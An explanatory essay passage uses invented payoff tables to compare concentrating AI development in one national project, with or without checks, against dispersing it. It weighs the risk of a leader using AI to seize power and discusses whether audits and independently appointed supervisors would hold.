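A country might try to keep the benefits of concentration and control it with measures that sacrifice little. The table adds this option to the earlier example of concentrated and dispersed AI, again with invented numbers.

| | Nobody abuses power | Someone abuses power | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Concentrate AI** | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| **Concentrate AI with checks** | 97 | 50 | 70 |
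| **Disperse AI** | 90 | 85 | 0 |

Audits and approvals slow the project slightly, so the country gives up 3 in good times and 10 in an attack. In return, someone who abuses power does much less damage. The worst outcome with these checks is 50, compared with 0 for each of the other options. The largest regret is 35, because dispersal would have delivered 85 instead of 50. The largest regret is 85 for concentration without checks and 80 for dispersal, so concentration with checks is the best option under both maximin and minimax regret.

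Concentration with checks has the highest expected value over a narrower range. If there is no danger of attack, it is the best option when the chance of abuse is between about 5.7 and 16.7 percent. Below that range, the checks lose more expected value than they save, and above it, dispersal is better.

As checks on the project, Forethought suggests sharing models with private companies, limiting the project's ties to the government, publishing what its systems can do, and forbidding it to lobby politicians or invest in media companies.

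The third option looks best partly because the table assumes that a dispersed country cannot defend itself. Under the milder attack considered earlier, which left the dispersed country at 60, both rules would still select dispersal. The value of 50 for an abuse of power under the checks is also open to doubt.

### Whether the checks would hold

Checks may either stop a would-be tyrant or fail completely. If the country ends up at 80 when they hold and at 0 when they fail, the figure of 50 is an average based on a five-in-eight chance that they hold. Maximin does not use averages, so the two cases need separate columns.

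| | Nobody abuses power | Abuse, and checks would hold | Abuse, and checks would fail | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Concentrate AI** | 100 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| **Concentrate AI with checks** | 97 | 80 | 0 | 70 |
| **Disperse AI** | 90 | 85 | 85 | 0 |

Every option now has a worst outcome of 0, so all of them rank equally under maximin. The largest regret of concentration with checks rises to 85, which puts dispersal ahead by 5 under minimax regret. That margin is too small to rely on, but concentration with checks no longer has a clear advantage. To restore it, supporters would have to show that the checks would still limit the damage after a determined leader had begun to dismantle them.

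Forethought doubts that checks inside a single project would hold, because they are a matter of policy and so "easier to go back on" than competition. It has seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring them. Competition can also fail, since companies can merge or collude, but a president cannot end it just by rewriting a project's rules.

Checks can also weaken without any change in the law. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that AI may replace the officials who would have objected to a power grab, and that there may be no good way for AI systems to report wrongdoing. Inspectors could then remain in place but have no officials to interview. Events may also move so fast, or powerful people may create so much confusion, that the public does not understand what is happening.

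Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose on the way to seizing power. They still expect the safeguards to help, partly because some people would consider a coup only if they saw a clear opportunity. This is plausible for an executive who has never thought of a coup, but less reassuring when a leader already intends to stay in office and has years to prepare.

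Leaders could use measures against a coup to prepare one. A president who accused an AI company's chief executive of plotting could demand government supervisors inside the company and then appoint allies to the posts. Each appointment might be legal. The president might also sincerely believe the accusation, and fear that the other side will seize power is a strong motive to seize it first. Most of the president's supporters would have good reason to object, since only a very small group can hold power in the end and allies often turn on one another.

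How a country appoints its supervisors matters more than how many it employs. Five inspectors cost the same whether the president picks them all or the courts, the governing party, the opposition, the states and a scientific academy each pick one. The second group is much harder to fill with the president's allies, as long as the president cannot dismiss its members.
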